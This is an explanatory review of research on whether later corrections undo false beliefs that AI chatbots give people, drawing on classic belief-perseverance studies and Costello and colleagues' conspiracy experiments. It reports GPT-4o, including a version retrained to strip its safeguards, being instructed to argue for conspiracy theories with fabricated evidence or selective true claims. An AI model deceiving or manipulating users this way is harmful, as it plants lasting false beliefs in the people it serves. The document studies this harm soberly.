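# Can later correction undo beliefs that people absorbed from an earlier AI system?

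## What it means to correct a belief that an AI system gave someone

Many people now look things up by asking a chatbot, and some of the answers are false. Often the error comes to light only later, when a second AI system gives a different answer, a label appears on the text, or a human reviewer disagrees. Researchers who study such corrections want to know whether the false belief goes away and, if some of it remains, how much and for how long.

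Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. One participant gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control behavior. The participant then talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the theory. It supplied fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99. After the participant read a notice that the AI might have used false information and talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims, the rating fell to 10.

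The correction may have fully worked for this person, but the case is only an illustration and doesn't show the average effect. The person gave the last rating right after the rebuttal, and nobody knows what rating they would have given if they had heard the truth first.

The *earlier system* is the AI system that first gave the person the belief, in this case the copy of GPT-4o that argued for chemtrails. A *downstream correction* is anything that comes later and is meant to undo that system's influence.

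### Kinds of correction

A *content correction* states which claim is false and why. A *disclosure* is a statement about the source, for example that a text is AI-generated or that a system turned out to be biased. It doesn't rebut any particular claim, so readers must work out which of their beliefs to give up, and they may be unable to.

A *warning* is a disclosure that comes before exposure. In the 2026 experiment *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, with 2,144 participants, a chatbot changed people's minds less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. The chatbot was arguing against misconceptions, so people who read the warning kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A statement about a source can make people discount everything the source produces, including the parts that are true.

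*Debriefing* means telling participants after an experiment that they were misled, and how. Costello and colleagues debriefed participants with a disclosure (the written notice) and a content correction (the second conversation). Participants gave their final rating only after both, so the result cannot separate the effects of the disclosure and the correction.

Content corrections also have a limit, because they need a false statement to correct. A system can influence a reader's judgment through *framing*, the selection, emphasis and wording that favor one view even when every statement is true. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, average belief still rose by 4.55 points. About 6% of the model's claims were false, so this is not a pure case of framing, but removing them would have left most of the argument intact.

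### Beliefs, attitudes and habits

The chemtrails rating measures a factual belief, the kind that a content correction addresses most directly. But people sometimes keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless (*belief perseverance*), or keep relying on information in their reasoning after it has been retracted (the *continued influence effect*).

An attitude can persist after the belief that caused it has been corrected. Suppose a chatbot summarizes a job applicant's file and wrongly mentions a dismissal for theft. The recruiter checks, finds that it never happened, and still likes the applicant a little less. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, gave this effect its name and found it in three experiments on negative political information, even when the correction came immediately. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) also found it in *Continued influence of false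 accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. Participants read mock social media posts about fictional politicians, and gave lower ratings to those who were accused in one post and cleared in the next than to those who were never accused. The gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which participants later recognized the posts correctly, so forgetting the refutation does not explain it. However, *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence from three experiments on a retracted story about a man's conduct.

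Habits of judgment are even harder to correct with a rebuttal. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Some volunteers received advice from a simulated AI, which was reliable except on samples with one particular mix of cells, where it was always wrong. Those volunteers kept making the same error after the advice stopped. They had learned the correct rule in a practice round before seeing the AI's advice, so it is unclear what a factual correction would have added.

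### Where the influence survives

The earlier system's influence can survive a correction in two places, the person's memory and text. If a caseworker discovers an error in an AI-written case summary and changes their mind about the case, but leaves the summary in the file, the next reader, whether a colleague or another model, starts from the uncorrected version. A *handoff* is the point at which one system's output becomes the input of another system or a person.

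One AI model can influence another's answers without any human believing anything. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave language models questions with relevant evidence and compared their answers with and without a message from another model. Of 2,667 questions that the receiving models could answer correctly from the evidence, they got 297, or 11%, wrong once they had the message. The researchers examined 82 of these switches, and in 77 the new answer was the specific wrong answer in the message. A second paper, *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), traces much of the influence between models to the free-form explanation that one passes to the next. Such an explanation can contain a verdict, implied by its wording, as well as an argument, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Either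 way, deleting a wrong score may do little to correct the error if the explanation that justified it stays in the file.

Giving the correcting system the text of the earlier conversation can also help. In the chemtrails case, the second copy of GPT-4o had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead. It needed the transcript because its task was to find and rebut the false claims in it.

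### The choice of yardstick

Whether a correction has worked depends heavily on the comparison used to judge it. The following invented numbers show average belief in a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | At the start | After the AI system's false claim | After the correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled, then corrected | 50 | 64 | 45 |
| Given only the correct information | 50 | no false claim | 38 |

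A person's *baseline* is their belief before any exposure to the earlier system. In the first row, the AI system raised belief by 14 points and the correction lowered it by 19, leaving people 5 points below baseline. But they were still 7 points above the *corrected-only comparison*, a group that had never heard the false claim and whose belief fell to 38 after receiving the same correct information. This gap is the *residual influence*, the difference that remains after correction between people whom the earlier system misled and a suitable comparison group. Here it is half the size of the original shift.

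The correction moved the misled group by 19 points and the other group by 12. It had more effect where there was more to undo, but not enough to undo it all.

Psychologists often use a different comparison group, people who see neither the false claim nor the correction. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes this as the standard laboratory design. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) describe a fuller version with a second group, people who read the misinformation but never receive a correction. They write that corrections typically reduce reliance on the misinformation relative to this second group, but often not to the level of people who never saw it.

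Their own scenario is a fire at a fictional warehouse. Because people have no prior opinions about an invented event, an unexposed group can serve nearly as well for comparison as a corrected-only group. People do have prior opinions about chemtrails, and correct information changes those opinions. An unexposed group would then stay near the baseline, and comparing the misled group with it could hide the residual influence in the same way.

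An unexposed group shows drift, meaning change that would have happened anyway. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, candidates with a refuted accusation were rated 0.56 standard deviations below never-accused candidates and 0.39 below their own initial ratings. The two figures differ partly because ratings of the never-accused candidates rose slightly in the meantime.

The baseline is also useful because it requires no second group and lets researchers count how many people recovered instead of averaging their opinions. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), 504 of 876 participants moved at least half a scale point toward the misinformation, and 364 of those 504 (72%) were still at least that far from their starting opinion after the retraction. An average can hide this kind of split, where some people recover fully and others hardly at all.

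The real data from Costello and colleagues resemble the invented table. In their first study, people whom the chatbot had misled and the debriefing had then corrected ended 5.8 points below their baseline, while people who had only talked to a chatbot arguing against the theory ended 12.1 points below theirs. In the second study, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. These differences suggest a residual influence of roughly 6 to 10 points, but the comparison is rough because the two chatbots had different tasks. The one arguing against the theory attacked it as a whole and was allowed to invent evidence, while the debriefing chatbot only had to rebut particular false claims. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a less forceful argument in the debriefing. A proper corrected-only comparison would give both groups the same correct information.

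None of these measures specifies how long after a correction beliefs should be tested. A rating taken minutes afterwards may make the correction look more effective than it is. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) observe in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* that people update their beliefs very well at first but rarely sustain the change.

### Kidd and Birhane's argument

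The best-known case for pessimism about later correction comes from Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane, then at the Mozilla Foundation. In *How AI can distort human beliefs*, a short article in *Science* in June 2023, they responded to AI developers who suggested that people should use the systems so that problems would surface and developers could fix them. Kidd and Birhane objected that fixing a system does not fix the beliefs of people who have already used it.

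Kidd and Birhane argue that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable, a tendency that appears in early childhood. Human speakers show doubt by hesitating, correcting themselves or saying "I think". The generative models of 2023, as Kidd and Birhane described them, gave fluent, confident answers without such signals, and companies encouraged people to regard the models as intelligent. People also believe a false statement more strongly the more often they encounter it, even when it contradicts something they already know. Building the models into search engines and phones would make these encounters more frequent.

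People ask a chatbot a question when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to changing their minds. The answer resolves the uncertainty whether or not it is correct. Their curiosity then drops, and they no longer weigh new evidence as they would have a few minutes earlier, so a later correction has to persuade someone who has stopped looking for an answer. Kidd and Birhane also worried about habits. A judge who has worked with a biased risk-assessment tool, for example, might absorb its pattern of scores and keep applying it after the law has banned the tool.

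Kidd and Birhane argued from general psychology and did not test corrections to AI output. Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood*, review the broader idea that learners keep their existing beliefs when they feel certain and look for more information when they feel uninformed. *Certainty is primarily determined by past performance during concept learning* (2018), one of the studies that Kidd and Birhane cite for the crucial step in their argument, tracked how certain people felt while they learned an abstract logical rule. Their certainty depended mainly on how well they had been doing, and less on the probabilities that an ideal learner would have computed from the same evidence. This makes it plausible that people can feel sure without good grounds, but the study did not test how people respond when told that a chatbot was wrong. Kidd and Birhane called for studies to measure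 how AI models affect human beliefs.

The chemtrails experiment shows how much care such a test needs. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, the uncertain people whom Kidd and Birhane expected to be most open to influence. The chatbot raised their belief, and the correction then lowered it below their baseline. This may be weaker evidence against the pessimistic view than it seems, because most participants never came close to the certainty that, on Kidd and Birhane's account, makes a belief hard to revise. The average participant in the first study started near the middle of the scale and rose by 13.6 points, to around 70, and the person who reached 99 was unusual.

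## What experiments without AI found about corrected beliefs

Kidd and Birhane's worry has a long history in psychology. Since the 1970s, researchers have given volunteers false information, retracted it and measured how much of the belief remained. Because they invented the information, they could decide who received it, which is hard to do with beliefs people already hold from everyday life.

### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

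*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 high school girls and 144 university women. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters had fixed the scores in advance. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, a web summary of the research, a third of the participants heard that they had judged 10 of 25 correctly, a third 17 and a third 24.

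The experimenters then explained that the scores were random. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still strongly affected how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do next time. In the second experiment, other volunteers watched the session and overheard the debriefing. Their impressions of the participant's ability persisted too, so hurt or flattered pride can't be the whole explanation.

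Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether a general theory about the world could also survive correction. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. All of the students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success. Forty then read in a debriefing that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had received the opposite version, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship.

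Afterwards the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to new test questions. Among students who were not debriefed, those who had read the pro-risk cases expected good firefighters to choose it more often than bad ones, by 41.8 percentage points. Those who had read the pro-caution cases expected good firefighters to choose it less often, by 10.9 points. The gap between the two groups was about 53 points. Among students who were debriefed, the gap was still 37 points, or 70% as large. Ten other students, who had read no cases, expected good firefighters to choose the risky answer more often, by an average of 19.4 points.

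This design avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a standard of comparison. Both groups learned that their evidence was worthless, so a fully successful debriefing should have left them with the same average belief. Anderson and colleagues concede that a student might have had good reasons to keep a changed opinion, for example because the cases brought other, genuine evidence to mind. But the two groups' opposite changes in belief cannot both be right, because risk-taking cannot be both better and worse for firefighters than students had originally supposed.

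The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. Without a debriefing, the gap between the two groups was about 81 points. After the debriefing, 84% of that gap remained among students who had explained the relationship beforehand, and 45% remained among those who had not. Each group had only ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant on the combined measures.

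The students' written explanations suggest why. Some who had read the pro-risk cases pictured a brave firefighter going into the fire while a timid colleague stood by and people died. Students who had read the opposite cases pictured a careful professional and a hothead who endangered everyone. Either picture remains plausible after students learn that the two original firefighters were made up. After the debriefing, one student in the pro-risk group warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

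### The warehouse fire

Most later research on the continued influence effect uses a different design, in which participants read about an event and learn partway through that one of the reports was wrong. The best-known version, from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), adapts an earlier story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a short circuit occurred near a closet containing oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later, they read that a police investigator has reported that the closet was empty. A control group reads from the start that it was empty.

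Participants then answer indirect questions, such as what could have caused the toxic fumes. In the 1994 experiment, people who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them much more often than the control group did, although both groups remembered the reports about equally well. The difference in mentions was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports a test of 61 University of Michigan students in which a retraction had little effect. Students who never saw a correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that relied on the paint and gas, and those who saw one gave 3.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the students who saw the correction, 80% remembered it. But when the researchers asked all 61 students directly what was responsible for the fire, only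 13% blamed the paint and gas. A direct question about a false claim can therefore miss much of the claim's influence on other answers.

The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the retracted claim gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers based on it, and the control group gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original figure. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the one measured.

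Laurent and colleagues also discuss a 2019 study in which Connor Desai and Reimers changed the control group's text so that these participants, too, read that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. Both groups then referred to the paint and gas equally often. This is close to a corrected-only comparison, and it showed no residual influence on that measure. Connor Desai and Reimers still read the result as continued influence, because the correction itself had introduced the control group to the paint and gas. Laurent and colleagues note that it could equally mean that the correction had worked. In this design, merely mentioning a false claim to deny it may account for some of what looks like a failed correction.

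### How much remains on average

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found that corrections reduced belief in it by a moderate amount, with a correlation of .35, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Corrections worked much better on misinformation constructed for experiments (.48) than on misinformation already in circulation (.14). They also worked less well on political misinformation (.15) than on health misinformation (.27). A false detail that a chatbot invents about an unfamiliar subject probably resembles the constructed kind, while a political claim that people have heard many times is likely to be harder to correct.

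These figures measure how far a correction moves people. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) estimated how much of the misinformation's effect remains afterward. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, corrections did not entirely remove the effect. The remainder was small, a correlation of .05 or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = .045). The strong persistence in the classic experiments is therefore not typical of the literature as a whole.

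Confusing these two quantities has already caused a dispute. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The statistics blog Data Colada explains the problem with the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. The diet achieved five pounds and fell short by five, but averaging +5 and −5 would wrongly suggest that it did nothing. The meta-analysis made a similar mistake by averaging what corrections achieved with what they failed to achieve. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín describe their analysis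 as combining several research traditions, including debunking, belief perseverance and continued influence. Those traditions use different comparison groups, so a single average across them is hard to interpret.

### When a retraction works fully

A retraction sometimes removes all measurable influence of a false claim, particularly when the claim is about a stranger's conduct. In the three experiments of *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral, such as that he liked to sing in the car. In the first experiment, one statement accused John of having an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later one retracted the accusation. The other two experiments used different misdeeds. In two of the three experiments, people who had read the retraction disregarded the accusation completely. In the other, some influence remained.

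These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Thorson and by Cohen and colleagues, in which political candidates still lost support after being cleared. One proposed explanation is that an accusation keeps affecting people's judgments when it fits other things they know or believe. Voters may already expect dishonesty from politicians, especially those of the other party, but they have no particular expectations about John. In earlier research, a retracted psychiatric diagnosis also continued to affect judgments of a patient, and that false label matched a common stigma.

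The researchers tried to create such a fit artificially. In the first experiment, participants also read that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, which an affair would explain. Adding such statements did not reliably make the retracted accusation persist. A single supporting detail may be too weak a substitute for a long-held prejudice, or the explanation may be wrong.

### Competing explanations

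Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a retracted claim continues to influence people. Most of the classic results fit more than one of them.

**A gap in the story.** Someone who reads about the warehouse fire builds an account of how it started and why it produced explosions and toxic fumes. Removing the paint and gas leaves these events unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but false account to a true but incomplete one. If so, a false claim should persist only when it explains something. In Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment, one group read about paint and gas only as goods sold in a shop across the street. These students gave an average of 1.13 answers that fit the paint-and-gas theory, compared with 3.40 in the group that read the retracted claim. Since 80% of them could remember what the shop sold, having the words in memory was not enough to produce the higher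 number.

The other prediction is that a replacement cause should help a correction work. In a second experiment, with 81 students, some learned that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

| What the reports said | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
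|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain retraction had almost no effect, while the arson evidence brought students' reasoning close to that of people who had never read about the paint. Students still directly mentioned the paint and gas about as often as before, though some of these mentions may come from recounting the reports.

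A gap in the story explains the suicide-note experiments less well. The debriefing gave another cause for the score by revealing that the experimenters had assigned it at random, but the false impressions still survived.

People may keep relying on a false claim because they fail to retrieve the correction. Both may be in memory, but a question about fumes may bring only the claim to mind. If so, a more memorable correction should work better, and people who remember the correction should show little influence from the claim. The evidence for the second prediction is weak. In the arson experiment, 95% of students who read the plain retraction remembered it, compared with 75% of those who also read about arson, yet the students who read about arson relied less on the false claim. Forgetting didn't explain the effect in Cohen and colleagues' experiments either. These results don't rule out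 the explanation altogether, because someone who recognizes a correction on a memory test may still fail to think of it when answering a different question.

A correction may remove a claim without removing the conclusions people have already drawn from it. Johnson and Seifert, in *Memory and Discredited Information*, describe an early version of this idea as an editing problem, in which people cannot find and change every inference they made before the correction. In the 1994 experiments, however, people who were corrected immediately made as many false inferences as those corrected later. This suggests that the editing problem is not the main cause, since an immediate correction should leave fewer inferences to change.

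The idea may still be right despite this result if people draw their conclusions while they are still reading the claim. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it weakened readers' conclusions about the character and likely behavior of the article's subject. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults, found the same pattern across several formats of correction.

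A correction of this kind often doesn't logically contradict the conclusion people drew from the original claim. For example, learning that someone did not commit a particular fraud does not prove that the person is honest. This could also explain the belief echoes in Thorson's experiments, where an attitude outlasted the accusation behind it. The dissertation *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, 2026) similarly concludes that corrections can debunk a claim while changing attitudes and intentions only a little.

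**Distrust of the corrector.** People may also keep a belief because they don't fully accept the correction. In earlier research on causal stories that Cohen and colleagues review, excluding people who had forgotten the retraction did not change the continued influence effect. The effect was notably larger, however, among people who said they did not believe the retraction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, and worse when that source was credible. Both findings make sense if people weigh the source of the misinformation against the source of the correction. Corrections also did worse after repeated exposure to the claim or after a delay, which fits memory explanations at least as well as it fits distrust.

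### Why some remaining belief can be rational

Unlike the other explanations, distrust need not involve any error. Suppose someone has no idea whether a claim is true, so they give it even odds, or 1 to 1. They then hear it from a source they judge to be four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by four, to 4 to 1, which is a belief of 80%.

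The person then hears a retraction from a source they only half trust. They judge that the source is twice as likely to issue it if the claim is false as if it is true, so they divide the odds of 4 to 1 by two. This gives 2 to 1, or a belief of 67%, which is 17 points above where it started even though they reasoned correctly throughout. If they had trusted the retraction as much as the claim, they would have divided the odds by four and returned to 50%. If the retraction had deserved twice that weight, they would have divided the odds by eight and ended at 1 to 2, or 33%, below the starting point.

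The 67% could be a failure to update or a reasonable response, depending on how much trust each source deserved. Most experiments don't measure this, so finding that some of a belief remains after correction doesn't show that the belief is irrational.

The calculation treats the claim and the retraction as separate pieces of evidence, one for the belief and one against it. A debriefing instead shows that the first piece was never evidence. Someone who still slightly suspects that it was real is justified in keeping only a small part of the belief it produced. For example, suppose a person's belief would be 80% if the evidence were real and 50% if it were invented. If they are 90% sure that it was invented, their belief should be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80%, or 53%.

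This is why the results with the firefighters are hard to justify as Bayesian reasoning. Anderson and colleagues interviewed the students afterwards, and none expressed suspicion of the debriefing. They thought that the relationship they had explained was the true one and that losing the two cases hardly mattered. The warehouse story is different because the police investigator first passes on reports that the closet contained paint and gas and later says that it was empty, so a reader could reasonably wonder which message to believe.

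### Corrections that leave less behind

If a false claim persists because it explains something, the best correction offers another explanation, as the arson experiment did. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis is consistent with this, since corrections that appealed to coherence had the largest effect (r = .55). But offering another explanation requires knowing what really happened, and a fact-checker can often show that a claim is false long before anyone has established the truth.

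A corrector may at least be able to explain why the false claim was made. *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994) starts from the observation that listeners expect speakers to say only what is true and relevant. When one report mentions paint and a later one denies it, readers wonder why anyone mentioned paint, and may decide that the first report had some truth in it. The researchers gave 116 students different versions of the warehouse story and counted answers that relied on the paint and gas. Students who never read about the paint and gas gave 0.70 such answers on average, and students who read the claim without a correction gave 4.05.

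A plain denial reduced the number to 2.16. Explaining the mistake reduced it a little further, to 1.74 when the reports said a truckers' strike had stopped an expected delivery of paint and gas, and to 1.85 when they said the cans in the closet had held coffee and soda. The most emphatic correction, which added that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises, was the least successful. Students who read it gave 3.16 such answers, though the difference from the plain denial was only marginally significant (p = .10).

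The evidence that explanations make corrections more effective is weaker than it looks. Bush and colleagues compared the two explanations with the two denials combined, and much of the difference arose because the emphatic denial worked poorly. Connor Desai and Reimers later tested the idea more directly with 365 Americans, who read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some were told that the false report was a lie, others that it was an honest mistake, and others only that it was false. The explanations made no detectable difference, and a second experiment gave the same result. Explaining how a mistake came about may be more useful than saying that a source lied or made a mistake, because readers also learn something about the closet from an explanation like the truckers' strike.

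The third remedy comes from the suicide-note study. Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary debriefing, which explained only that the scores were false, with a *process debriefing*, in which the experimenter also explained belief perseverance and how it can make a false impression persist. The process debriefing generally eliminated participants' false impressions of themselves. A similar explanation given in advance is less effective. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a specific warning that described the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on a retracted claim but did not eliminate it.

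A process debriefing suits beliefs that people have supported with their own reasons, because it draws their attention to those reasons. Anderson and colleagues suggested a more active version, in which people would have to explain after the debriefing why the opposite might be true. For example, a student who had imagined a brave firefighter would also have to imagine a careful one.

### Discrediting the source

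A corrector can also attack the credibility of whoever made the claim, which is a form of disclosure. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with correcting the claim itself, in an experiment with 292 Americans. Each participant read five invented news articles. In one, a researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug also treats the symptoms of menopause. Depending on the version, a gynecologist then said that the claim was false, revealed that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or did both. Participants later answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

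Reliance averaged 4.11 for articles without the false claim and 6.87 for articles that contained it unchallenged. Discrediting the source alone lowered the average to 5.17, removing about 60% of the claim's effect on reliance. Correcting the claim alone lowered it to 4.62, removing about 80%. Doing both lowered it to 4.17, which was statistically indistinguishable from the average for articles without the claim.

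Discrediting may have worked partly because every version that challenged the claim or its source also told readers to disregard the original information. The claims were also plausible enough that people who had never seen them scored above 4, which made it easier for a correction to bring those who had back to that level. Participants answered the questions only about a minute after reading, so their answers don't show whether such gains last.

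A second experiment, with 564 participants, compared discrediting a person with discrediting a media outlet. Participants received no correction of the claim itself. Pointing out a conflict of interest or a record of false statements reduced reliance on the claim for both kinds of source, but never eliminated it. A record of false statements reduced reliance more when the source was a person, perhaps because readers expect an outlet that publishes a lot to make some mistakes.

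Discrediting the source also made participants less willing to believe claims that nobody had challenged. Their average rating of how far they would believe new statements from the same person fell from 5.86 to 4.60 after they learned of the conflict of interest, and to 4.10 after they learned of the poor record. This distrust is sensible if the source is a habitual liar, but if the source is usually right, it can lead people to doubt true statements.

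How a source is discredited may also matter. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier study of misleading claims by scientists. Accusing a scientist of dishonesty or a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim as much as rebutting it did. Calling the scientist sloppy, or pointing to a degree from a university with low standards, had no effect. A chatbot's mistakes look more like carelessness than a hidden interest, so discrediting an AI system may not reduce belief the way discrediting a person can.

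## Experiments that rebut an AI system's false claims point by point

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented events and human sources. Unlike a news report, a chatbot can answer a person's doubts as they raise them, so beliefs formed this way might be harder to correct. Costello and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,724 participants. Participants had one AI conversation that misled them about a conspiracy theory, then another that rebutted the false claims.

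### How the conspiracy experiments worked

Participants described a theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. An AI classifier checked that they were unsure. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In Study 1, 178 of the 1,092 participants chose theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and 101 chose theories about COVID-19.

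The chatbot in Study 1 was a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had retrained to remove nearly all of its safeguards. Study 2, with 814 participants, used the ordinary GPT-4o. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and raised belief in them by nearly as much. In both studies, the researchers told the chatbot it could invent evidence.

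People who had heard the case for the theory then received the correction. They had to pass a comprehension check on the written notice before talking to the second chatbot, which had instructions to cover all the false claims in its first message. They could leave after sending it one message or send up to ten.

The table gives average changes in belief, in points on the 0-to-100 scale. The researchers estimated each change separately, so the rows don't add up exactly.

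| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misled group: change after the first conversation | +13.7 | +11.9 |
| Misled group: change after the correction | −17.7 | −14.6 |
| Misled group: final belief compared with baseline | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Group argued out of the theory: final belief compared with baseline | −12.1 | −12.9 |

In both studies, the correction moved people further than the misleading conversation had, and further than the opposing chatbot moved people who had never been misled.

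After the first conversation, participants misled by the chatbot rated its arguments 4.11 on a five-point scale, while those whose chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory rated its arguments 3.84. The misled group also found their chatbot more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose by half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with about a third of a point in the other group, and they became somewhat more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

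After the correction, participants rated only the theory they had discussed. Someone may have stopped believing in chemtrails but still been slightly more suspicious of the government than before, and the final rating would not measure that.

### How much influence remained

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction "more than undid" the effect of the misleading chatbot. People's belief did end up below the baseline, but the new evidence in the correction would probably have lowered it even if nobody had misled them.

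The misled group ended 6.3 points higher in Study 1 and 9.7 points higher in Study 2 than the group whom a chatbot argued out of the theory. Costello and colleagues do not make this comparison. A rough calculation from their published statistics gives a 95% range of about 4 to 9 points for the gap in Study 1 and 7 to 13 points in Study 2, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

The same figures also support a more favorable reading. In Study 1, the correction closed more than two thirds of the gap between misled people's beliefs after the first chatbot and the other group's final beliefs. In Study 2, it closed about three fifths of that gap.

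The gap still only suggests residual influence, because the opposing and correcting chatbots had different tasks. If a participant already had their own reason to suspect a cover-up, the correction might not have addressed it, and any belief that remained for that reason would not have come from the earlier system.

The gap could also understate the remaining influence. Misled participants had just read that the AI might have deceived them, and they could easily guess which answer the researchers now hoped for, which may have lowered their ratings.

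In Study 1, 16% of the people whom the chatbot argued out of their theory moved by 40 points or more, while 8% of the misled group moved that far toward theirs. The minority who abandoned the theory almost entirely therefore pulled down the comparison group's average. The gap between the groups' averages could mean that most misled people kept a little extra belief, or that fewer of them gave up the theory altogether.

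In both studies, only the misled group received the correction. A cleaner test would give the comparison group an unrelated conversation first, then give both groups the same rebuttal. It would also measure belief again weeks later, because all of these ratings came right after the correction.

### Which part of the correction mattered

These experiments can't separate the effects of the notice and the rebuttal, but earlier work on AI and conspiracy theories suggests that the rebuttal did more. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews follow-up analyses in which chatbots reduced belief when they offered factual counterevidence and alternative explanations. When the researchers told a chatbot to persuade people without counterevidence, the effect disappeared.

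A correcting system's effect also depends on its instructions. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), some participants discussed a financial misconception with a chatbot instructed to correct it, and others with a chatbot instructed only to discuss it. The correcting chatbot reduced the misconception, especially among people who held it strongly, while the other chatbot entrenched it. Putting the belief into words without a chatbot also entrenched it, but less than discussing it with the second chatbot did.

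Participants already held these misconceptions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a belief that came from another AI. But it suggests that Costello and colleagues tested correction under favorable conditions. They told their second chatbot that the first had misled the participant, gave it the transcript, and instructed it to rebut the first chatbot's claims. Someone who simply asks another chatbot for an assessment of a false claim provides none of that.

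### Misleading with true statements

A rebuttal of false claims has less to correct when the AI's claims are true. In Study 3, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people without lying or inventing evidence. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose, though by much less than before.

Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in such conversations.

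When the model did argue for a conspiracy theory, the published averages imply that belief rose by roughly 8 points, about two thirds of the increase in Study 2. So the ban on lying removed only about a third of the model's persuasive effect in these conversations.

Costello and colleagues also used an AI fact-checker with internet access to score the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100. In Study 3, claims for the conspiracy theories averaged 90 and claims against them averaged 91. Even in the studies without the ban on lying, false claims don't seem to have been needed to raise belief. In the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1 and by 9.7 in Study 2. However, the researchers did not randomize accuracy within each study, so these conversations may have differed in other ways, such as the topic.

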